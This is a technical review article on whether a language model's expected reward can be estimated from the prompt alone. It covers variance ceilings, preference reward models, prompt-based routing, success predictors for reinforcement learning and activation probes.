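# Can a language model estimate, from the prompt alone, the reward its full response will receive?

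## What is being estimated, and how well it could be estimated

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To answer a prompt, a program runs the network on the text so far, picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. Developers then score finished responses to train models and to compare them.

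A response can be scored only after it is written, but an estimate made from the prompt alone would have practical uses. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) uses such estimates to send each prompt to whichever of five models should answer it well at low cost. The question is also of theoretical interest, because if a model had a good estimate of its own score before writing a word, one might suspect that it had already worked out what it was going to write.

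### From prompt to score

Each run of the network is a forward pass. The network turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and at earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are the network's activations. After the last layer a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one number per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Because the procedure repeats token by token, the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product, as in the formula of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025):

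π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, the program samples each token using the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

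A model computes the activations at the last token of the prompt before it writes any of its response. Researchers train probes to find out what information these activations carry. A probe is a small predictor, usually linear, that takes activations from a frozen model as input. A linear probe estimates some quantity from an activation vector h as a weighted sum, w·h + b. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, for example, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last few tokens before the response to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or coding problem. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information in a form that a simple formula can extract, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

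The score comes from a rater, which may be a person, a network or a program. In preference training, people look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response together and outputs one number, so that preferred responses get the higher numbers. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₀ at

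σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only differences within a prompt enter the formula, which in principle leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores arbitrary.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need such a network. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats training on such tasks as reinforcement learning with a single step. The policy receives a question, produces an answer and receives a reward, and is adjusted to raise the average reward. Evaluators also prompt a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade responses, for example from 1 to 10.

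### Realised and expected reward

Write Y, with a capital because it is random, for the response that the policy happens to produce. The realised reward r(x, Y) is the score that this one response receives. The expected reward, or value of the prompt, is the average over all the responses the policy might have produced, each weighted by its probability:

V(x) = E[r(x, Y)], with Y drawn from π(· | x)

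Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in 7 attempts out of 10. Then V(x) = 0.7, while the realised reward on each attempt is either 1 or 0. For a given policy and rater, the prompt determines V(x) but not whether the next attempt will succeed, which also depends on random draws not yet made. The best forecast for that attempt is therefore 0.7, even with full knowledge of the problem and the model.

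V(x) depends on the policy and how it is used, so the same prompt can have many values. Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguish between whether a single greedy answer is right, whether a majority vote over several sampled answers is right, and whether at least one of several samples is right. If a model solves the algebra problem in 70% of single attempts, at least one of five attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time. V(x) is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the reward varies between responses. It is the same for a prompt whose responses all score 5 and a prompt whose responses score 1 or 9 with equal chance.

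Nobody can list every possible response, so researchers estimate V(x) by sampling. Hasanaliyev and colleagues average the scores of 32 responses per prompt, while Lugoloobi and colleagues draw 50 for their smaller models and 5 for the largest. These averages still vary by chance, and the amount of variation affects how accurate any prediction of them can appear.

### Measures of accuracy

R² compares a predictor's squared errors with those from always guessing the average score. If four prompts have scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, guessing 5 every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which total 20. Predictions of 3, 4, 6 and 7 reduce the total to 2, so R² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. R² is 0 for the constant guess and 1 for a perfect predictor, and it is negative when a predictor does worse on new prompts than the constant guess. Hasanaliyev and colleagues got −0.21 on mathematics prompts for one pairing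 of model and reward model.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only how well the order of the predictions matches the order of the actual rewards. Predictions of 50, 51, 52 and 53 for the same four prompts are very inaccurate, with an R² of about −432, but they put the prompts in the right order and so have a rank correlation of 1. Swapping the middle two would lower it to 0.8, and reversing the whole list would give −1.

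AUROC applies to outcomes with two values, such as pass and fail. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. For example, if two successes had predictions of 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures had 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four success–failure pairs would be in the right order. The AUROC would be 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### The ceiling on any estimate from the prompt

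A rater may give the same response a different score on another day, so a single score can depart from V(x) for two separate reasons. Let D be the amount by which this response's average rating differs from V(x), and N the amount by which this particular rating differs from the response's average rating. Then

r = V(x) + D + N

For any one prompt, D averages to zero over responses, and for any one response, N averages to zero over ratings. The three parts are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add:

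Var(r) = Var(V(x)) + Var(D) + Var(N)

The total variance in reward is the sum of the variance between prompts, between responses to one prompt, and between ratings of one response. This follows from the law of total variance, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies to model evaluations with only two parts, the variance between questions and the variance around each question's mean.

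Now take any predictor f that sees only the prompt. Its average squared error is

E[(V(x) − f(x))²] + Var(D) + Var(N)

and the choice of f affects only the leading term. The best possible predictor is V(x) itself, and the highest R² that anyone can reach is Var(V(x)) / Var(r), the between-prompt share of the variance.

Suppose the variances due to the prompt, the response and the rating are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ceiling on R² for a single score is then 0.5. If the target is instead the mean score of 32 responses, each with its own independent rating, the unpredictable variance falls to (0.3 + 0.2)/32, or about 0.016, and the ceiling rises to 0.5/0.516, or about 0.97. Rating one response 32 times raises the ceiling only to 0.5/0.806, or about 0.62, because it averages out the disagreement between ratings but not the variation between responses. The ratings of the 32 responses need to be independent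 because, if one lenient person gives them all, averaging does not remove the leniency.

So how good an R² is depends on what is being predicted. In this example, an R² of 0.45 would be close to the highest achievable for single scores, but would leave more than half of the predictable variance in 32-response means unexplained.

The ceiling applies to probes as much as to outside observers. A forward pass over the prompt involves no random draw, so the activations at the end of the prompt are a function of the prompt. They determine the probability of each possible next token but contain no information about how the random draws during sampling will turn out.

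Other measures have ceilings as well. Miller considers a pass/fail test in which the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, so the R² ceiling for a single attempt is one third. A predictor that knew every success probability exactly would reach an AUROC of 5/6, about 0.83, because a model passes some hard questions and fails some easy ones by chance. If the target is the mean of K attempts, the R² ceiling is K/(K + 2), which is 0.71 for 5 attempts and 0.96 for 50. If the success rates in Lugoloobi and colleagues' data were spread this way, the probe for their largest model would have had a lower ceiling than the probes for the smaller ones, because its target averaged fewer attempts, even if there were no difference in what the models encode.

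### How large the shares are in practice

Real coding problems tend to be less evenly spread. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems, and an automatic judge accepted or rejected the code. For the 14 models with comparable settings, differences between problems accounted for 0.59 to 0.95 of the pass/fail variance, with a median of 0.744. Averaged over all the models, 79.7% of problems had the same result on all five runs, so chance made little difference. However, they sampled at temperature 0.3, and they warn that the between-problem share depends on the temperature and on how many problems of medium difficulty the test contains.

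Rewards for open-ended responses can be estimated much less accurately. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models each answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, ten times. The same five models graded every response from 1 to 10. The design separates differences between questions, responses and judges, leaving a residual that mixes grading noise with individual judges' reactions to individual questions and responses.

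| Responding model | Between prompts | Between responses | Between judges | Residual | Between-prompt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.53 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 24% |

The last column divides each model's between-prompt variance by its total variance, which gives the ceiling on R² for one score from a randomly chosen judge. If the judge is known, a predictor can adjust for that judge's general severity, so the judge column can be dropped from the total. This raises the ceilings to between 32% and 50%. The true ceiling for a known judge is probably higher still, because a predictor may also be able to tell from the prompt how that judge reacts to that kind of question,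 and Zhu and colleagues' model counts that variation as residual.

The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. MindEval is a set of 50 simulated mental-health support sessions with different patients, all graded on the same criteria. By the same estimates, differences between its prompts account for only 2% to 5% of the variance, because the prompts are so alike. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that, across 5,000 varied prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in an LLM judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The responses came from more than one policy, so part of the remaining variance reflects differences between policies rather than random sampling.

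Rating noise also varies a great deal from rater to rater. A reward model gives essentially the same number when run twice on the same text, so studies that use one avoid that part of the variance. Human noise differs too much between tasks for a single figure to serve for all of them. In the annotation study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and picked the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Five people labelled every conversation turn for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. But the ratings of nine annotators for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

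LLM judges are also inconsistent when they repeat the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judge models to compare the same pair of responses 50 times, for each of 29 tasks, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. He deliberately chose closely matched pairs, so this rate is closer to a stress-test result than to a typical one. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that sampling new responses produces 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as re-running a fixed panel of judges. Re-running a panel is a milder change than replacing one judge with another, which may explain why this result looks like the reverse of the MT-Bench one.

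### When decoding is deterministic

At temperature 0 the variance between responses disappears, so *Brittlebench* (2026) drops that term from its formula. Some of that variance can become variance between questions. Suppose each of Miller's questions, whose success probabilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1, is a true/false question that the model answers in one token. Greedy decoding then turns every success probability above one half into a certain pass and every one below into a certain fail. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the R² ceiling for a single score rises from one third to 1. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar shift in real data. When he compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed the main source of variance from the sampling of answers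 to differences between questions, while the total stayed about the same.

With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the response and, apart from rating noise, the score. This is only approximately true in real systems. Yagubyan's judges were still not fully consistent at temperature 0, and he points to batching and rounding in the hardware as possible causes. In the ideal case, anyone with the model's weights has all the information needed to know the score, but may have no quicker way to compute it than generating the response.

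### Four readings of the question

People who ask whether a model's reward is predictable from the prompt may have any of four claims in mind:

- Someone can predict the reward, by whatever method.
- The responding model's own activations encode the estimate, in a form that a probe can extract.
- The model can state the estimate when somebody asks for it.
- The model acts on the estimate, for instance by reasoning for longer or by declining to answer.

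Evidence that someone can predict the reward is the easiest to get and implies the least. A teacher can often predict which exam questions a pupil will fail, even if the pupil can't. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict expected reward from a summary of the prompt made by a small separate network that never sees the responding model, so their success isn't direct evidence of what that model's activations contain. Probe results are also hard to interpret, because some of what a probe picks up may be little more than the topic of the problem. For two Qwen mathematics models, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes reached a rank correlation of 0.64 with the models' success rates, while a simple predictor based on the words in the problem reached 0.47.

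An encoded estimate need not affect what the model says or does. Training may never have connected the relevant directions in the activations with anything the model says about itself. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Lugoloobi and colleagues could extract a prediction of the model's own success, but the length of its reasoning followed how hard people find a problem and diverged from how often the model solved it. Behaviour is also weak evidence that an estimate exists, because a model that reasons for longer whenever a problem is long might appear to use an estimate of success when it has none.

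None of the four claims alone establishes that the model plans, meaning that it represents a later word or goal in advance and that this representation helps produce it. V(x) is an average over many responses, and experience with similar prompts can be enough to estimate it. A model that had learned that it does well on derivatives and badly on counting problems could hold an accurate estimate, report it on request and ask for help with the counting, without representing any step of a solution. A model could also plan without estimating its reward. For example, it might settle on the rhyme that will end a line before writing the line, but have no estimate of what a rater will think of the poem.

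## Predicting rater scores without looking inside the responding model

An outside predictor takes the prompt as input but has no access to the responding model's activations. If it estimates the expected reward V(x) well, then the estimate doesn't require information computed by the responding model. However, when the rater is a reward model trained on human preferences, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that any predictor could learn V(x).

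### The arbitrary constant in preference rewards

Developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model by minimising the average, over all the comparisons in their data, of

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the response that people preferred and y₋ is the other one. Now take any function C of the prompt and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). The new difference is

[r(x, y₊) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₋) + C(x)] = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

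The constant cancels, so r and r′ fit any set of preferences equally well. But the expected reward changes from V(x) to V(x) + C(x). Suppose a reward model gives scores of 1 and 3 to two responses to a prompt. The higher-scoring response then has an 88% chance of being preferred. Adding 100 to both scores leaves that chance at 88% but raises the average score from 2 to 102.

Later training doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, under the usual objective of raising reward while staying close to the starting model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this difference does matter when someone applies a non-linear formula to the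 rewards, so they subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. For helpfulness, their reference score was the 85th percentile of the scores that the starting model's responses would get. To find it, they scored 64 responses per prompt and trained one model to predict the mean of those scores and another to predict the standard deviation. The model that predicted the mean was an early predictor of expected reward, but they used it only as part of their training method and did not measure its accuracy.

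C(x) is predictable in principle because it depends only on the prompt, but the variance ceiling doesn't tell us how hard it is to learn from examples. If C(x) varied arbitrarily from one prompt to the next, the scores on thousands of prompts would not help predict the score on a new one. Only experiments can show whether real reward models behave like this.

### Expected reward from a prompt embedding

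Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 4,000 prompts from open-perfectblend, a public training set for chat models, with 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five models each wrote 32 responses per prompt at temperature 1, for a total of 640,000. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) and Gemma 1 (7 billion). Three Bradley–Terry reward models scored the responses, and the quantity to predict was the mean of the 32 scores.

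Their predictor uses an off-the-shelf embedding model, with fewer than half a billion parameters, to turn the prompt into a vector v(x) of 1,024 numbers, and estimates the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. Ridge regression chooses the weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the squares of the weights. Half the prompts were set aside for testing, which left only 2,000 examples for fitting 1,024 weights, so without the penalty the regression could fit chance patterns. The regression received no category labels. Each pairing of a responding model with a reward model had its own weights.

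The table gives the lowest and highest R² among the five responding models.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

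So the constant isn't arbitrary in practice, at least for these reward models. But the predictors were estimating the mean score of 32 responses, and averaging removes most of the sampling noise. They would explain less of the variance in single scores.

Part of the R² over all prompts comes from differences between categories. If a reward model usually scores coding answers higher than chat answers, a predictor that recognises only the category will have a positive R² overall but an R² of about zero within each category. With OpenAssistant-RM, all 20 within-category values are lower than the overall value for the same responding model. With InternLM-RM, the predictor explains very little of the variation in mathematics scores and almost none in instruction following, where it does worse than a constant guess for both Llama models. With GRM-2B-RM, however, R² is higher within coding than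 overall. Its scores for mathematics and instruction following cover a narrow part of its full scale, so poor predictions there add little to the total error.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative, for why the scores are so regular. Preference data usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a reward model built from a pre-trained language model may do best by using one scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would link the scales of different prompts.

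A reward model might score answers to recipe requests two points higher than equally good answers to legal questions. A predictor that learned this constant offset would have a higher R², even though the offset contains no information about how well the responding model answers.

### Comparing models on the same prompt

Differences between models avoid this problem. The constant depends on the prompt and the reward model but not on the responding model, so for two models A and B it cancels:

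[V_A(x) + C(x)] − [V_B(x) + C(x)] = V_A(x) − V_B(x)

If the predictors had learned only that some prompts lead to high scores for every model, the predicted gap between any two of the five models would be the same on every prompt.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether the predicted gaps were informative by using them to forecast, for each pair of models, which model's response to each test prompt would score higher. A gap that was the same for every prompt would give an AUROC of 0.5, even if one model were much stronger. The actual AUROCs were high and nearly identical to those of logistic regressions trained directly on each pair's wins and losses, so five separate predictors performed about as well as ten pairwise ones.

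A higher expected reward doesn't always mean more wins. Suppose model A always scores 5, while model B scores 4 in nine responses out of ten and 20 in the tenth. B has the higher average, 5.6, but loses 90% of comparisons. Hasanaliyev and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each model's rewards are subgaussian, which roughly means that values far from the average are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If one model's expected reward is higher by Δ, then the chance that its response wins is at least

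1 − e^(−Δ²/(4σ²))

A gap of 3σ guarantees a win rate of at least 89%. The bound is conservative. With exactly normal rewards, a gap of 1σ already gives a win rate of 76%, but the bound guarantees less than 50% when the gap is below about 1.7σ. The bound applies to the gap between the true expected rewards, so prediction errors can cause more wrong choices.

The main test was routing, which means choosing a model for each prompt before any model has answered. The router picks the model with the highest value of

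predicted reward − λ × cost

where the cost is proportional to the model's size and λ sets how much cost matters. For example, suppose the predicted rewards are 3.0 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one, with costs of 70 and 8. At λ = 0.005 the values are 2.65 and 2.56, so the large model gets the prompt. At λ = 0.01 they are 2.30 and 2.52, and the small one does. Hasanaliyev and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the expected reward of the best model for a prompt and that of the chosen one.

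For all three reward models, this router offered better combinations of regret and cost than using a single model throughout or choosing at random. It also did better than a shuffled copy of its own choices, which used each model as often as the router did, and so cost the same, but matched models to prompts at random. The router's advantage over the shuffled copy must therefore come from matching particular prompts to particular models.

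Some of that matching could just be sending coding prompts to the model that is best at coding. To check, Hasanaliyev and colleagues added a router that is given each prompt's true category and picks the model with the best cost-adjusted average in that category. The prediction-based router did better with OpenAssistant-RM and InternLM-RM, so its predictions must distinguish prompts within categories. With GRM-2B-RM, the category router had slightly lower regret at one of the more expensive settings. In some categories, one model won most of the comparisons under that reward model, which left little to gain from choosing a model for each prompt.

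A repeat of the test used MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions, with four models and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This reward has no arbitrary constant, because a 1 means a correct answer on every question. The prediction-based router nearly matched one that was given each question's subject. That is a good result for a router without subject labels, but recognising the subject might be enough to explain it.

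An earlier router, Zooter, avoids the constant by never estimating an absolute reward. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Routing to the Expert*, had six models with 13 billion parameters each answer about 48,000 prompts, and scored the answers with a reward model. For each prompt, they turned the six rewards into shares that add up to one:

share of model i = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + … + e^(r₆))

and trained a network with 86 million parameters to predict these shares from the prompt. Adding C(x) to all six rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the shares stay the same. To reduce noise, they also mixed each prompt's rewards with the average rewards of prompts on the same topic.

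Zooter ranked first on 44% of 26 test sets, compared with 31% for Llama-2-Chat, which Lu and colleagues treat as the best single model. But WizardLM, another of the six models, had a slightly better average rank (1.83, against 1.94 for Zooter). Having all six models answer and a strong reward model pick the best response worked better than either, ranking first on 72% of the sets. No router could fully close that gap, because a reward model that reads the finished responses can also pick one that happened to turn out well.

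In Hasanaliyev and colleagues' tests on open-perfectblend, Zooter and their own router performed about equally well. They infer that Zooter works because expected reward is predictable. That is plausible, since a network must capture the differences in reward between models to predict their shares. But equal performance doesn't prove that the two routers use the same information. When a model joins the pool, their method needs just one new predictor, while Zooter's network has to learn a new set of shares.

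### Inferring success from past results

Each of Hasanaliyev and colleagues' predictors belongs to one fixed model. During reinforcement learning the policy changes with every update, so a predictor soon describes a policy that no longer exists. The usual solution is a critic, a second network that developers keep training alongside the policy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, propose instead to describe the policy by its record on other prompts and to infer its chance of success on a new prompt from that record. Their predictor, also called V0, works as follows:

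1. It takes 256 prompts that the policy has already attempted, each with a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.
2. A frozen embedding model converts these prompts and the new prompt into vectors of 1,024 numbers.
3. A small trained network, the adapter, converts each vector into 1,008 features, which play the role of columns in a table.
4. TabPFN, a network pre-trained to make predictions from small tables, takes the 256 rows with their results and the new row without one. In a single forward pass it outputs a probability of success.

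When the policy improves, the 256 results change but V0's weights stay the same. Only the adapter needs training, and this happens in advance.

The record is needed because the same problem can have very different values for different policies. Zhang and colleagues describe a geometry problem about complex numbers that a model with 4 billion parameters solves and one with 1.5 billion does not. Both start with nearly the same derivation and correctly reduce the problem to finding the shortest distance from a point to a circle. The larger model then measures along the radius, while the smaller one switches to trigonometry and makes mistakes. An observer could not tell from the prompt or the first half of the solution which model would succeed.

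To train and test V0, Zhang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with three models and saved about 247 checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, from each run. They estimated each checkpoint's success rate on each problem from ten attempts and counted rates above one half as successes. For comparison, they trained a critic with the same architecture as the policy. The table shows the AUROC for ranking problems within a single checkpoint. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

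| Policy | First epoch: V0 | First epoch: critic | All epochs: V0 | All epochs: critic | Unseen problems: V0 | Unseen problems: critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.887 | 0.708 | 0.913 | 0.840 | 0.710 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.689 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.637 | 0.879 | 0.830 | 0.693 | 0.527 |

V0 has a large lead in the first epoch, before the critic has had much chance to learn. Over all epochs the lead shrinks, and for Qwen3-4B it almost disappears.

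### Judging the policy instead of the problem

A predictor trained on many policies can reduce its error without using the new problem. Suppose one checkpoint solves 80% of its problems and another solves 20%, with equal numbers of examples from each. Always predicting 0.5 gives an average cross-entropy loss of 1 bit. Always predicting 0.8 for the strong checkpoint and 0.2 for the weak one reduces the loss to 0.72 bits. Zhang and colleagues call this a shortcut because the predictor estimates the policy's general strength without learning which problems the policy can solve.

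To discourage it, they add a second loss. They take two problems from the record of the same checkpoint, one that it solved (xᵢ) and one that it failed (xⱼ), and minimise

−log σ(s(xᵢ, H) − s(xⱼ, H))

where H is the checkpoint's record and s is V0's score before its conversion into a probability. Adding the same amount to every score for a checkpoint has no effect on this loss, so learning the checkpoint's general strength doesn't reduce it. The algebra is the same as in a Bradley–Terry reward model, except that the constant that cancels belongs to the policy instead of the prompt. The final training objective gives this ranking loss a weight of 0.25 and cross-entropy a weight of 0.75.

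Adding the ranking loss to cross-entropy raised the AUROC only modestly, from 0.686 to 0.705, so the shortcut had not stopped V0 from learning about problems. The shortcut also can't explain the AUROCs in the table, which compare problems within one checkpoint. A predictor that relied only on the checkpoint's strength would give all of those problems the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5.

V0 could achieve a high within-checkpoint AUROC by learning only which problems are hard in general. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared predictions for different checkpoints on the same problem, where knowing the problem's general difficulty doesn't help. V0 ordered 88% to 96% of these pairs correctly, compared with 55% to 68% for the critic. Good results on both tests don't quite show that V0 has learned how particular policies fare on particular problems, though Zhang and colleagues take them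 as a sign that it has. A rule that added the policy's general strength to the problem's general easiness would also do well on both tests, without any information about what a particular policy is unusually good or bad at.

### How much comes from having seen the problems

In the main test, V0's training data could include a test problem together with a different checkpoint's result on it. V0 might therefore have learned that this problem is hard. Such knowledge helps prediction, since just looking up the policy's success rate on the same problem in the previous epoch gives AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.86.

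Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test on problems that were not paired with any checkpoint in V0's training data. V0's AUROC fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7, and the critic's fell nearly to chance (last two columns of the table). V0 did learn something general about which problems a policy can solve, but much of its accuracy in the main test probably came from having been trained on the same problems.

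A much simpler method may come close to 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also tested a predictor that averages the policy's recent results on the 64 most similar problems. Its AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.69 in the first epoch, when few of the problems would have had earlier results to look up. These figures come from the main test, so they aren't directly comparable with V0's results on unseen problems, but they suggest that resemblance to past problems provides much of the information an outside predictor can use.

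V0 also predicts better with a longer record. Its AUROC was 0.538 with 32 past results, 0.589 with 128, 0.705 with 256 and 0.733 with 512. A short record may contain too little information about the policy. It also gives TabPFN fewer examples for learning which features are associated with success, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better information about the policy.

Even imperfect estimates can be useful in training. The reinforcement learning method in these experiments, GRPO, compares several responses to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all of them succeed or all of them fail. Zhang and colleagues used V0 to decide how many responses to sample for each problem. The trained model scored 50.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 44.6% when they used success rates from the previous epoch instead and 41.0% when they sampled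 equally for every problem. On MATH 500, an easier test, the previous epoch's rates worked slightly better than V0.

### Correcting the estimate with a few responses

V0 can be badly wrong about unfamiliar or very complex prompts, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, warn. Their follow-up method checks each estimate against a few actual responses. Let v be V0's estimate and m the average reward of k responses, with rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The combined estimate is

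w × m + (1 − w) × v, with w = b / (b + 1/k) and b = max(0, (m − v)² − 1/k)

The term 1/k is the largest variance m can have by chance. If the disagreement between m and v is within this range, b is zero and the method uses V0's estimate alone. Suppose V0 estimates a success rate of 80%, so that v = 0.6. If three of four responses succeed, m = 0.5 and the disagreement is small, so the combined estimate stays at 0.6. If all four fail, m = −1 and w is about 0.90, so the combined estimate drops to −0.84. In that case the method may also sample more responses, up to 16.

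In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with this method learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than those trained with two standard alternatives. However, training failed to converge with only one or two responses per prompt. Chance results then often looked like serious conflicts with V0's estimates, so the method discarded good ones. The method also no longer predicts from the prompt alone once it samples a response.

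### Prediction without access to a plan

Being able to predict the reward from the prompt is not evidence for or against the model planning its response. The prompt-only predictors worked only from prompts and past scores, so they could capture which kinds of prompt a policy does well on, but not how it produces its answers. If a policy settled on its whole answer before writing the first word, its scores would depend on that plan, but a predictor fitted to them would give the same predictions for a policy that chose each word without looking ahead and scored equally well on the same prompts.

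## Reading expected success from the model's own activations

A prompt and a record of past scores can be enough for a useful estimate of expected reward, but this doesn't show whether the responding model computes such an estimate itself as it reads the prompt. To find out, researchers have trained probes on the model's activations from before it starts writing. Nearly all of this work predicts whether an answer will be correct, so the rater is an automatic check and V(x) is the model's success rate on the question.

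### Training a probe on the prompt

The researcher runs a model on a prompt, stops before the first response token, and saves the activations from each layer at one or more of the last positions. Earlier positions are less useful because they carry no information about the rest of the question. The model then answers, and a program scores the result. After repeating this for hundreds or thousands of questions, the researcher fits a probe that predicts the scores from the saved activations, and tests it on new questions.

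Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They averaged the activation vectors of the questions that a model answered correctly, which gives μ₁, and of the questions it got wrong, which gives μ₀. With w = μ₁ − μ₀ and m as the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with activation vector h gets the score

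score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then w = (2, 0) and m = (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) gets a score of 0.5, slightly on the side of success. The second coordinate has no effect because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted their probes by regression instead, with a penalty on large weights. They took activations from the markers that a chat format adds after the question to end the user's turn and start the model's. For each model and set of problems, they kept the layer, position and penalty that worked best on validation problems.

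### Factual questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all at temperature 0. They used a set of 10,000 trivia questions only to choose a layer for each model. Predictions from early layers were poor, and accuracy levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer ranged from layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

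They then computed w from other trivia questions and tested it, without refitting, on five more sets of questions. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the trivia questions, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Activation probe | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
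|---|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.734 to 0.826 | 0.759 to 0.852 | 0.502 to 0.643 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680 to 0.825 | 0.583 to 0.723 | 0.499 to 0.637 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 to 0.880 | 0.663 to 0.710 | 0.500 to 0.758 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586 to 0.770 | 0.568 to 0.638 | 0.500 to 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 to 0.858 | 0.337 to 0.528 | 0.499 to 0.913 |
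| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.499 to 0.601 | 0.558 to 0.598 | 0.503 to 0.598 |

On new trivia questions, the embedding predicted success better than the activations for five of the six models. A more flexible predictor, which used decision trees on the same embeddings, beat the activation probe for all six. The activation probe did better on most of the other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain transferable information about the model's own competence that the meaning of the question does not.

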